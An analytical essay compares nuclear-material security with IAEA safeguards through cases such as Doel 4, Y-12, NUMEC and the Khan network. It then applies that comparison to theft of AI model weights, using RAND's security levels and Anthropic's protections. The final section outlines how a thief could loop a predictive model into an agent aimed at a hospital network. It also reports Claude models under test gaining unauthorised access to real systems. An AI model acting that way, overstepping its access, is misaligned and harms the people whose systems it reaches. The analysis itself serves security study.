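None of the protesters was an insider, and they neither entered the building nor stole anything, so the case is poor evidence about how well the plant would have stopped an employee. It does show how staff with no bad intentions can waste expensive equipment, though culture is only part of the explanation. One contractor ran the security equipment and another supplied the guards. Federal officials believed they could not order the equipment contractor to make repairs while it had a stopgap in place, such as sending a guard to look. Budget pressure had reduced patrols. If the government had retrained the guards and left these arrangements alone, the next camera to fail might also have stayed broken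 for months.

### Doel 4, 2014

On 5 August 2014, somebody opened a valve at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium and drained the oil that lubricated its steam turbine. According to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*, about 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes and the repairs cost €30 million. The turbine was in the non-nuclear part of the plant. The plant shut down automatically, and the reactor restarted on 19 December.

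The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports that investigators blamed an employee or subcontractor who had a legitimate reason to be in the area. There was no camera near the valve, and the badge system had serious weaknesses. Investigators also found locks filled with glue and pumps that somebody had shut down. After seven years the investigating magistrate closed the inquiry without charging anyone.

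The saboteur's motive is unknown. He or she may have been angry with a manager, had a political motive or acted under threat, and each would suggest something different about the workplace. Electrabel, the plant's operator, says in *Doel 4* that it has since added cameras and locks, restricted access and given all staff further instruction in security culture. These measures may be sensible, but they do not show that poor culture caused the sabotage. The clearest failure at Doel was that someone could reach the valve alone and leave no record.

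### How many thefts are there?

Countries report losses and thefts to the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, which contains 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that 359 of them, nearly 8%, likely involved trafficking or malicious use. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) counts 730 thefts or attempted thefts, more than half of them during authorised transport. That share rose to nearly 70% in the past decade.

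In figures up to 2023, the IAEA found that only 14% of these incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium, plutonium or thorium. The rest involved other radioactive material, such as medical and industrial sources, or contaminated goods. For 2024, the IAEA (2025) recorded 147 incidents, of which three were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use and 123 were not. It did not have enough information to classify the other 21.

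These figures are a poor guide to insider theft. Countries report voluntarily, as Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* notes, and the IAEA classifies each incident based on the information the country chooses to supply. A fall in the numbers could mean better security or less reporting. The larger problem is that countries can't report thefts that nobody has noticed. If Smirnov had caught an earlier train, his uranium might never have appeared in any record.

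### Measures against insiders

Vetting means checking an employee's background before she gets access and usually at intervals afterwards. It works only if a future thief already looks different from her colleagues. Smirnov was honest for decades before he stole anything, and no background check can identify an employee whose family will be kidnapped next year to force her to steal. Vetting also casts suspicion on honest people. If one of 1,000 employees is a future thief, and a check flags 90% of future thieves and 5% of honest people, it will probably flag about 51 employees, 50 of them honest. Dismissing them all would be unjust and would leave the remaining staff resentful.

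The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with the material. It would have seriously hindered Smirnov, who needed an empty room. The rule works only if the second person pays attention and does not join in. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, about 10% of the crimes were conspiracies between insiders. In 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons plants tried to steal 18.5 kg of HEU. Yet none of the nuclear security experts surveyed from most of the countries with HEU or separated plutonium rated a conspiracy of insiders as highly credible. The two-person rule is probably weakest when employees can choose their partners.

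Kikuchi recommends separating the control of material from the accounting for it, which prevents one employee from both taking material and hiding the loss. Kikuchi also recommends drawing up frequent balances for small parts of a plant so that a slow theft shows up sooner. These measures work only if the accountant is willing to question a colleague's figures, since an accountant who accepted any loss below 3% would have missed Smirnov's theft.

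Compartments restrict each employee to the rooms and information her job requires, so they are one of the few defences against a passive insider. They also spread warning signs across offices, so recognising a threat depends on colleagues in different offices sharing what they know. Before the US Army major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, two counterterrorism offices each thought the other was monitoring his emails to a suspected terrorist.

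Exit monitors detect radiation from material that somebody is carrying out. They still require some trust in colleagues, because somebody has to keep them working. A manufacturer once gave an expert from the US weapons laboratory at Livermore a sample that its monitor was supposed to detect, and he carried it through unnoticed three times out of five. Even a poor monitor can be useful against a slow theft. If it catches only one vial in ten, a thief who carries out 26 vials one at a time, roughly Smirnov's number, has about a 6% chance of getting them all through, compared with 90% for a thief who takes everything in one trip.

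The calculation fails if the thief knows when the monitor is off. In the mid-2000s, Bunn visited a Russian institute where staff had to pass an American radiation monitor and a less sensitive Russian one on the way to a vault. Every Thursday the building next door processed medical isotopes, and the radiation set off the American monitor. The staff therefore switched it off that day, and every employee knew this.

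Reporting systems depend on employees to tell managers about colleagues' odd behaviour, even at the risk of a quarrel or a lost friendship, and on managers to act on those reports. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and talked about a coming holy war, but apparently none of his fellow union members reported it. Police in Yemen arrested him in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda. There is no sign that he harmed any of the plants.

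A thief would find it much harder to defeat all these measures than any one of them. But most of the measures depend on colleagues who take the possibility of theft seriously, so the IAEA tries to improve culture as well as equipment.

### The IAEA's model of culture

The IAEA's model, published in 2008, draws on the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, who argued that people's visible habits grow out of beliefs they rarely state. The model's foundation is the belief that a credible threat exists and that security matters. Principles such as leadership, personal responsibility and learning from mistakes rest on this belief and guide decisions. Management systems put the principles into practice through training, maintenance schedules, clear duties and checks on staff. The result is visible in behaviour, with managers setting an example and listening to bad news, and staff following procedures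 and staying alert.

The Thursday habit could have started at any of these levels. Perhaps the staff did not believe that a colleague would steal. Perhaps they did believe it, but their managers cared more about avoiding delays, or nobody was responsible for finding a substitute for the monitor. A lecture about terrorism might help convince the staff that a colleague could steal, but it would not provide a substitute.

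A site assesses its own security culture by surveying staff, usually anonymously, interviewing some of them, reading documents and watching people work. Surveys alone can mislead because employees know the right answers. If nearly everyone claims to challenge strangers without a badge, but an assessor without one walks around unchallenged for an hour, the walk is better evidence than the survey. When Bunn and Sagan wrote in 2014, regulators in most countries, including the United States, did not require sites to have any programme for assessing security culture.

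Treating staff decently is part of protecting against insiders. In a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 92% of the attacks followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute. Bunn and Sagan recommend inexpensive measures such as fair complaints procedures, praise for good work and action against bullying managers. They admit that nobody knows how much resentment contributes to nuclear theft. Smirnov, who wanted money for a refrigerator, had a grievance with the economy that better management would not have resolved.

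### Is culture a useful explanation?

Eugene Habiger, a former head of security at the US Department of Energy, said that good security is "20 percent equipment and 80 percent culture". The percentages are a slogan, since equipment and culture can't be measured in a common unit. Culture is also easy to blame after a failure. Once protesters have reached a facility's wall, every ignored alarm looks like a sign of complacency, but the same habits may exist at many sites where nothing has happened.

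Y-12's record supports this criticism. Before the 2012 break-in, officials considered it one of the most innovative and best-performing sites in the American weapons complex. Their ratings relied heavily on reports based on the contractors' self-assessments. In 2004 the Department of Energy's inspector general found that Wackenhut, the contractor that supplied the plant's guards, had cheated on mock attacks for years. Managers told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target. The guards scored "outstanding", and the contractor collected $2.2 million in bonuses. A month after the break-in, an inspector found a copy of the next day's security test in a guard official's patrol vehicle, according to the inspector general's office.

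Bunn and Sagan's own evidence has a related weakness. They chose failures to learn from them, so their cases cannot show how often the same faults are harmless. They also cite the computer sabotage study's finding that 97% of the saboteurs had worried a colleague or supervisor beforehand. To judge how useful such worries are as a warning, a manager would also need to know how many harmless employees had caused them.

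Some signs of poor security culture are visible before anything goes wrong. In 2001 American auditors photographed a security door propped open at a Russian nuclear site, even though the staff knew the auditors were coming that day. Managers can measure how many days a camera stays broken, how long guards take to check an alarm, and how many staff report a planted fault. These measurements don't show what staff believe, but managers can act on them before a theft occurs. Culture is most useful as an explanation when it prompts such checks rather than replacing the search for specific faults.

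### When the institution gives the order

A good security culture makes staff loyal to the institution and its rules. Kikuchi quotes an early American policy document's "strong presumption" that nuclear staff "will be guided by national policy". According to the document, any attempt to take material would therefore probably be small and involve only a few people. That inference is reasonable when the suspect is a thief, but staff who follow national policy would also be useful to a government planning a diversion.

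If the government orders plutonium out of the vault for a bomb, vetting may already have removed the employees most likely to disobey. Two people will carry out the order together, as the rules require, and officials will tell the accountant what to record. An employee who reports her suspicions will report them to the people who gave the order, and secrecy laws may forbid her to tell anyone else. The Iraqi scientists who prepared to extract HEU from reactor fuel in 1990 were following their leaders' orders. Some employees might refuse on grounds of conscience, but their security training would have taught them to protect the plutonium from thieves, and probably not from their own government.

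## Where the two systems overlap and where neither fits

The government that IAEA inspectors are there to check also runs the guards, accounting and cameras that protect its plutonium from thieves. Johnston and Maerli compared the two systems in detail, with this fact at the centre, because they kept meeting officials who treated IAEA inspection as ordinary plant security at which foreigners were present.

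### The guard and the inspector

Most of their comparison fits in a table:

| | Physical protection | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who defends | The state and the plant's operator | The IAEA |
| Who is suspected | Outsiders and disloyal employees, usually unidentified | The government of the inspected state |
| Who owns the building and the material | The defender | The suspect |
| What resources the suspect has | Those of one person or a small group | Those of a whole country |
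| How fast a response must come | Within seconds or minutes | Often months later, after long analysis |
| What being caught costs | Injury, prison or death | Diplomatic trouble, perhaps sanctions |

Ownership probably matters most. A bank installs alarms in its own building, but IAEA inspectors have to install their equipment in facilities controlled by the state they are monitoring, and leave it there unattended.

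A state has far more resources than a thief, but Johnston and Maerli's figure for the gap, a million to a billion times, is rough because it comes from comparing the number of people on each side. A country of ten million outnumbers a gang of ten by a million to one, but nearly all of its people have nothing to do with deceiving inspectors. A more realistic opponent would be a few hundred good engineers with a budget and a laboratory, which is still far beyond what most thieves could manage. Johnston and Maerli also concede in a note that the thief might be a foreign state, which is an important exception.

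A thief risks her own life or freedom, but an official who cheats inspectors on his government's orders is unlikely to go to prison for it. His government may be penalized instead, or it may avoid penalties by stalling and bargaining.

The two systems also differ in how reports of a loss are received. A plant employee who reports one embarrasses the supervisor who hears it. An IAEA inspector's superiors are supposed to want such reports, but accusing a government causes an international quarrel, so they will want stronger evidence before they act.

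Johnston and Maerli complained that no treaty covered physical protection inside a country, but the 2005 amendment to the Convention now does. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, also requires all UN members, including those outside the Convention, to account for nuclear material and secure it. Johnston and Maerli hoped that states would someday promise each other minimum standards of protection. Neither the amendment nor the resolution goes that far, and each state is still responsible for protecting its own material.

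### Grams and significant quantities

Both systems use a ledger of nuclear material. Larsen, Crawford and Gibbs, in *Comparison Between Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security*, explain why a ledger that satisfies the IAEA may be of little use against a thief. A security manager wants to know quickly if a few grams have left a particular room, so that guards can close the exits. An inspector wants to know within months whether the country has lost a significant quantity. The IAEA has to reach a conclusion about the state but does not have to find the missing material.

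The two systems therefore divide a plant differently. For security, Larsen and colleagues recommend many small material balance areas, each with one process and one responsible person. No area should cross a security boundary. For safeguards, a whole site can sometimes be a single area.

Balancing smaller areas more often makes much smaller losses detectable. The annual balance of the reprocessing plant in the earlier example could reliably reveal only a loss of about 263 kg. Suppose the plant divided its 8,000 kg a year among ten separate lines and balanced each one daily. Each line would handle about 2.2 kg a day, and the same 1% uncertainty would give a standard deviation of 22 g. An alarm set at three standard deviations would have a 95% chance of detecting a one-day loss of about 100 g, and the plant would have around five false alarms a year. No real plant would do this well, because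 the plutonium in tanks and pipes adds uncertainty. A thief who took 5 g a day would also usually escape notice, though she would need more than four years to collect 8 kg.

Larsen and colleagues add that large areas save inspectors work, since a sample need not grow in proportion to the stock. That is true only if the loss inspectors are looking for grows with the stock. To have a 90% chance of finding a fault that affects 4% of the containers, they would check 44 containers in a store of 100 but only 56 in a store of 1,000. But if each container holds 2 kg of plutonium, 4% of the larger store is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. To have the same chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity, which would leave four containers empty, they would have to check 438.

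Accounting alone is too slow to stop a thief, however small the areas are, so security staff add controls on the material itself. Between inventories, they check that containers and seals are intact. They also compare a shipment with its papers before it leaves the area. The IAEA does not monitor these controls directly.

Larsen and colleagues conclude that good domestic accounting supports safeguards but that the reverse does not hold. A country that builds its accounts to catch thieves will have most of what it needs to report to the IAEA, but one that builds them only for the IAEA may send perfect reports every month and still be unable to tell which room lost 100 g on a given day. They warn that some governments wrongly assume that material under safeguards must also be secure.

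Domestic accounting supports safeguards only if the government passes on true figures. Better measurements then leave less room to hide a diversion in the material unaccounted for. But a government that wants to falsify its figures can do so as easily with an excellent ledger as with a poor one, and it will know exactly how large a loss its instruments would miss.

Larsen and colleagues want the two systems to share resources, whereas Johnston and Maerli call it "dubious" to share monitoring equipment. These positions are partly compatible, because inspectors can check some shared resources more easily than others. They can use the operator's figures because they test them against their own measurements. They have much less to test a camera's footage against, because the camera is there to record what happened while they were away.

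### A camera on the suspect's wall

A plant's own security camera is there to catch intruders and dishonest employees, and the plant can keep both out of the room where the recordings are. An IAEA camera of the same model records what the plant's owner does, and the owner's staff pass it every day, control the power supply and the lights, and may be alone with it until the next inspection. A burglar might have four minutes to defeat a camera, while a government that expects inspectors once a month has about a month.

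A government can also prepare to defeat monitoring equipment. It may insist on understanding any device that foreigners bring into its plant, often for a stated reason that is good, such as that the device might start a fire or transmit secrets. Its engineers can then practise on a copy. Encryption makes it hard to alter a camera's pictures after they are taken, but it does not stop anyone from putting a false scene in front of the lens. In 2003 Johnston and Maerli called protecting such cameras from tampering "a largely unsolved problem".

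Seals have a similar weakness. Some governments will not let foreigners handle their containers, so the plant's staff may have to attach the IAEA's seal while an inspector watches. A dishonest employee may also install a domestic seal, but his employer wants to catch him.

Johnston and Maerli also worried that inspectors left measuring equipment and reference samples, protected only by seals, at the plants they inspected. Suppose inspectors calibrate their detector with a reference can labelled 2 kg, but the government has secretly reduced its contents to 1.8 kg. The detector will read 1.8 kg as 2 kg. The government can then take 200 g from each of 40 cans, a significant quantity in total, and every can will pass. Inspectors could catch this by bringing their own reference sample or by using a second method. A guard checking employees at the exit seldom has to consider whether the plant's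 operator has tampered with his instruments.

### What inspectors need to know

Plant security depends partly on secrecy, but safeguards require foreign inspectors to see the plant and its inventory. Each inspector is one more person who knows where the plutonium is, and a thief or a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit him.

Inspectors need to know much more about the material than about its defences. They can count the cans in a vault without learning how long the guards take to arrive. The conflict between the two systems is therefore limited to information that both an inspector and a thief would want, such as where the plutonium is, what form it is in and when it will move. Johnston and Maerli thought the question of how much to tell inspectors about transport was still largely unresolved.

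Managed access deals with part of the problem by letting the plant's staff, for example, cover a control panel or remove papers before the inspectors come in. The two sides could also agree to limit how many rooms the inspectors see and let the inspectors choose which. If the government is hiding forbidden work in three of a building's 50 rooms and inspectors pick ten at random, they have about a 50% chance of entering at least one of the three. The government keeps 40 rooms private, and the inspectors get much better evidence than they would from a tour the government had planned.

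Confidentiality rules govern information after it is shared. Under the amended Convention, a state that receives information in confidence from another state may pass it on only with the provider's consent. Such rules help a government that mainly fears a careless leak, but they do little for one that believes, as Iran's does, that the inspectors are passing information to its enemies.

Findlay argues for keeping safeguards and physical protection politically separate, even though it might seem efficient to have one team inspect both the accounts and the guards. Governments can discuss fences and staff checks fairly calmly because nobody is accusing them of seeking nuclear weapons. If the same visit could also lead to that accusation, some would probably stop asking for advice on physical protection.

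### Apollo, Pennsylvania

In 1965 the US Atomic Energy Commission took stock of the HEU it had leased to the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) for its fuel plant in Apollo. By early 1966 the Commission had confirmed that 178 kg of uranium-235 had gone missing since the plant opened, according to Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair*, an introduction to a collection of declassified documents. Known processing losses could explain about 84 kg of this, which left 93.8 kg, nearly four significant quantities, unexplained.

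Suspicion fell on Israel, which was developing nuclear weapons at the time. NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, had close business and personal ties to the country, and in September 1968 four Israelis connected with its intelligence services visited the plant. Shapiro denied that anyone had diverted uranium. Prosecutors never charged him, and he died in 2016.

The most important evidence against Israel is samples that the CIA reportedly took near its nuclear complex at Dimona in 1968. They are said to have contained uranium so highly enriched that it must have come from the American plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, which supplied NUMEC. But the CIA has not published the measurements. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the government's investigators had found no meaningful match with the uranium at Apollo, though Mattson disputes this. In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that he had seen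 armed strangers loading what looked like canisters of HEU onto a lorry in early 1965, with papers for a ship to Israel. He spoke fifteen years after the event, and after the plant's later owner had dismissed him.

The losses may also have an innocent explanation. US government auditors reported in 1967 that the plant had lost about 1.2% of the uranium it had received, well below the 3% loss allowed at Leonid Smirnov's plant in Podolsk. Another 90 kg went missing in the mid-1970s, after Shapiro had left, and investigators traced more than half of it to places such as workers' clothes, the floor and the equipment. *Nuclear material doled out ‘like it was candy’ 50 years ago* (Thomas, 2017) suggests that some of the earlier uranium may be in the company's old waste dump.

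Gilinsky and Mattson (2014), in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?*, believe it did, partly because NUMEC lost a larger share of its HEU than other American firms did. A White House official who heard the CIA's case in 1977 called it "persuasive, though not conclusive". Congress's auditors reviewed the affair in 1978 and found that no investigation had reached a definitive answer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*. The suspicion is reasonable, but the public evidence does not settle it.

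The weakness of the controls is much clearer. In February 1966 the Commission's staff told the commissioners that the agency's accounting rested on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" and might not reveal a deliberate diversion. NUMEC simply paid for the uranium it lost. The Commission valued 61 kg missing from one contract at $736,600, and at that price a significant quantity cost the company about $300,000. Nobody at the Commission checked NUMEC's nuclear shipments to Israel. When FBI agents interviewed Shapiro that June, they asked about his links to a foreign government but not about the missing uranium.

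If NUMEC's managers sent the uranium to Israel, this was a diversion by a private custodian that deceived its own government. If Israeli agents took it without the managers' knowledge, it was a theft by a state. IAEA safeguards would have detected neither, because they did not cover the plant. The usual division between state and non-state suspects does not help either. Larsen and colleagues define a non-state actor as someone not acting under the lawful authority of any state. An Israeli agent would have had Israel's authority, but no more right to the uranium than a private thief.

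### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch firm that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. He went home with knowledge of their designs and suppliers and ran Pakistan's enrichment programme. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not received a proper summons. From the late 1980s, his network of engineers and businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, which also received a bomb design.

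The trade became public after October 2003, when a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya was diverted to an Italian port and searched. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said his government had not authorised the sales. Pakistan's president pardoned him, and foreign investigators never got to question him directly.

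In the Netherlands, Khan was an insider working for the benefit of a foreign state, at least in the end, but in Pakistan he was the lawful head of a laboratory. If he sold the laboratory's technology without his government's approval, he resembled an employee who embezzles plutonium, but if senior officials approved, the sales were state policy. Outsiders could not be sure which was true, even when they had the goods and knew who the customers were. Pakistan had not joined the NPT, so it had not made the promises that safeguards on a whole country are meant to verify.

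Most of what Khan's network sold was not nuclear material. The Convention's rules on theft cover plutonium and uranium, but not a drawing of a centrifuge. Copying a drawing leaves the original in place, so an inventory will not reveal the theft, and no one can recover every copy. Resolution 1540, which the Security Council passed two months after Khan's confession, covers weapons, the means of delivering them and related materials. The equipment declarations under the Additional Protocol also help, but neither measure would help much against a copied drawing until somebody started to buy parts.

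### After the Soviet Union

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the government responsible for its nuclear material disappeared, but the material stayed where it was. Soviet controls had relied heavily on watching people and closing borders, which became harder when the police were short of money and the borders had moved. Smirnov's theft in 1992 and the attempt to steal 18.5 kg of HEU in 1998 followed.

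Safeguards were designed to detect a state secretly diverting nuclear material to make bombs. Few people feared this of Russia, a nuclear-weapon state that already had thousands of them. The danger was that Russia could not stop others from stealing its uranium. Physical protection was the right kind of remedy, but the rules left it entirely to Russia, which could no longer pay for it.

The United States responded by helping to pay for better controls at Russian sites. Its Department of Energy sent experts and equipment, and by March 1996 Congress's auditors were reviewing progress across the former Soviet republics (GAO, *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, 1996). Johnston and Maerli call this cooperative protection and distinguish it from inspection, because the Americans were there to help Russia catch its own thieves. The Russians still had to show a recent enemy where their defences were weak.

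In 1994 Kazakhstan let the United States fly out roughly 600 kg of weapons-grade uranium that it had inherited at a fuel plant. This removed the risks of both theft and diversion, which neither guards nor inspectors could have done. But it depended on Kazakhstan not wanting the material and trusting the United States to take it. Johnston and Maerli mention the more ambitious idea of international sites where several countries would jointly guard and account for their material. No such site existed when they wrote.

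### Zaporizhzhia

Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Ukraine had accepted comprehensive safeguards on all its nuclear material. Russia, as a nuclear-weapon state, had no such obligation, and it soon claimed ownership of the plant.

Neither system had a rule for a nuclear plant seized by an invading army. The design basis threat and the amended Convention both leave out invading armies. The safeguards agreement was between the IAEA and Ukraine, but Ukraine no longer controlled access to the plant. Diplomats at an NPT review conference in August 2022 drafted a text expressing "grave concern" that Ukraine's loss of control had kept both its authorities and the IAEA from ensuring effective safeguards. The conference did not adopt it.

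The seizure also made the idea of an insider less clear. Ukrainian employees kept running the plant under Russian control. An employee who secretly reported to Kyiv was disloyal to the people giving her orders but loyal to the plant's lawful owner.

Russia has little reason to take the Zaporizhzhia plant's fuel for bombs, because it already has plenty of weapons-grade material. The greater danger is that fighting or neglect causes a release of radiation. The IAEA placed staff at the plant in September 2022, but they could only observe and report, not make the Russian soldiers leave. Findlay notes that the agency's reports on Ukraine were the first to cover nuclear safety, security and safeguards together for a single country. Some people have proposed adding rules about attacks on nuclear plants to the existing treaties on nuclear security. Findlay expects most governments to think this would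 stretch the treaties too far.

### Material for weapons

Material that a nuclear-weapon state keeps for its weapons falls outside both systems. The government cannot divert this material to weapons because it is already meant for them, but someone could still steal it, and it is no less attractive to a thief than civilian uranium. Y-12 is a military plant, as was the site of the attempted theft in 1998.

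Other governments must therefore rely on the owner's word that these stocks are safe. Findlay calls their security a "much-neglected topic". Secrecy is part of the reason, since the exact shape and composition of a weapon component could help somebody design a bomb. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way for inspectors to verify military plutonium that the two countries no longer wanted. An instrument would measure the contents of a sealed container and show only whether they passed agreed tests. Both sides had to trust that the device worked as claimed, as with the camera on the suspect's wall. The three parties built prototypes but never put the scheme into operation.

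### Holders and takers

It is more useful to distinguish safeguards from physical protection by the suspect's right to the material than by whether the suspect is a state. Safeguards deal with a lawful holder who might divert the material, and physical protection deals with someone trying to take it without any right. Safeguards are usually said to deal with states and physical protection with everyone else, but Apollo shows that a state can be the thief, and possibly that a company can be the diverter.

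The amended Convention already relies on a similar idea. It forbids moving nuclear material across a border "without lawful authority", and it lists embezzlement (taking something one holds in trust) separately from theft. Harmful interference with a nuclear plant is a crime unless the law of the country where the plant stands permits it. A host government can therefore make some acts lawful by approving them, so such a treaty offers poor protection against that government.

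Guards, secrecy and domestic accounts are useful against a taker, even one backed by a foreign intelligence service, though they would have to be much stronger than those needed against a burglar. They are of little use against a holder, because the holder runs them. Someone outside the holder's control has to do the checking, with instruments that the holder cannot secretly alter.

Zaporizhzhia is an awkward case for this distinction because Russia took the plant without any right and then had a holder's control over it. Ukraine is the legal owner, but an inspector deciding whether to trust a camera needs to know who controls the plant. Khan is also hard to classify, because a laboratory director who lawfully controls secrets and sells them on his own account is a holder from his staff's point of view but a taker from his government's.

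There can also be several holders, one above another. NUMEC held uranium that belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, so the Commission was the outsider that should have checked the company. It was badly placed to do so because it was also trying to build up a private nuclear industry. Gilinsky and Mattson argue that it steered the FBI away from a criminal investigation because the case would have exposed how little control it had over bomb material in private hands.

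## Theft of a scientific AI

Suppose a research institute holds a scientific AI of the kind Bengio and colleagues propose. A few thousand scientists query it over the internet, a second copy of the system screens the answers, and the institute stores the weights on computers rented from a cloud company. A thief might want the weights, the ability to query the system, or dangerous answers that someone else has already received.

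The weights are the most valuable part of the model to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief with the weights therefore gets the benefit of the training for little more than the cost of running the model. The thief also needs the architecture, which is the plan of how the weights fit together. Many more employees know the architecture than have access to the weights, and the thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

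Stolen access is worth less than stolen weights because the custodian can revoke it. In April 2026, contractors who labelled data for Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models. They had access to one of these, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's own report. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and says that nobody reached the weights.

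An answer that explains how to make a pathogen spread more easily may fill only two pages. A thief can take it from a scientist's laptop, or from the institute's records of past questions, without gaining access to the AI. Those records need particular care, because if they keep the text of dangerous answers that the screening copy withheld, they will accumulate the answers that nobody was supposed to see.

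### Copying and removal

A thief can copy an AI's weights, as Khan copied centrifuge drawings, without anything going missing from an inventory. The only evidence is in the records of who opened the file and what data left the building. RAND warns that most intrusions by skilled, persistent groups go on for years before anyone discovers them.

The Convention's rules on recovering stolen plutonium work because a kilogram of it can be in only one place. Police who seize a disk of stolen weights cannot know whether the thief made another copy. He can sell the same weights to ten buyers and still have them. The custodian's one small advantage is that a fragment of the weights is nearly useless. A buyer could have combined Smirnov's uranium with uranium from other thieves, but only the missing pieces of the same model can complete a stolen fragment.

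By 2024, RAND knew of one certain and one arguable case in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody soon put them on the internet. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Neither leak required a break-in. Both companies also give away the weights of other models, so these cases are better evidence of how easily a copy spreads than of how much harm it does.

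### Turning a predictor into an agent

The safety of an AI that does not act depends partly on how its custodian runs it, and a thief can run it as he likes. Bengio and colleagues say that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into its queries would make it an agent, so their plan rules out any persistent loop of this kind.

A thief could build the loop with a short program, without changing the model's weights. The program gives the model a description of a hospital's computer network and prompts it for the command most likely to open the patient records. It runs that command, adds the result to the description and prompts the model again. The model still only answers questions, but the two together pursue a goal.

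The thief can also leave out the screening copy, and another planned safety feature would help him. Bengio and colleagues want the system to estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause various harms, so that it can block the risky ones. A thief who wants to cause harm can ask for the same estimates and choose the action rated most likely to cause it. The better the system judges its own uncertainty, the less time he will waste on plans that would fail.

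An improvised agent of this kind may be clumsier than a system trained to act, especially on long tasks. But a thief who wants a weapon may not need an agent, because people can carry out the plan themselves. Unlike nuclear material, an agentic system may also try to leave by itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, under test without their usual cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

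### RAND's five levels

Much current discussion of weight security uses RAND's 2024 scale. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and military takeover. It sorted attackers into five categories by their resources and defined a security level to match each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

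| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Logins with a second proof of identity, records of access |
| 2 | Professionals making an opportunistic or moderate effort | Guarded data centres, monitoring of every copy of the weights |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people, software that makes copying hard |
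| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use |

RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer, he has a 25% chance of getting through two layers, about 6% for four and about 0.4% for eight. As with the nuclear plant's two sensors, the calculation is wrong if one administrator's password opens several layers.

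The experts largely agreed about the lower levels and disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought level 3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible". Even its definition of level 5 is cautious, requiring only a plausible claim that the system stops most top-priority operations by leading states.

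RAND's levels resemble a design basis threat, which describes the attackers a nuclear plant's operator must be able to stop. The state decides which attackers those are, whereas RAND left that choice to the AI companies.

### What Anthropic claims

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it describes in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). That month, it also narrowed the range of attackers that the security standard covers. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's influence. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

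According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 says that the ASL-3 protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no developer of leading models can currently stop such insiders or states. The company can see its rivals' defences only from outside, but RAND's conclusion about level 5 makes the claim plausible.

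The risk report lists ten security measures, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone gets access to the weights, a list of the only programs allowed to run, and hourly renewal of the most powerful logins. In the public version, Anthropic blacked out caveats to six of the ten without revealing which six. The secrecy may be justified, as with the defences of a nuclear plant, but outsiders cannot tell what the caveats are.

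In the October 2026 update of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic says it hopes to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but cannot promise any particular level of protection against future ones. This is a weak standard for a scientific AI, because most attackers are probably amateurs and criminals, while the few that Anthropic excludes are the ones best able to use a stolen model for weapons research. Anthropic aims to make a general improvement in its security by July 2027. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company's current safety policy treats RAND's security level 4 as a recommendation for the whole industry, although Anthropic has not lowered its existing protections.

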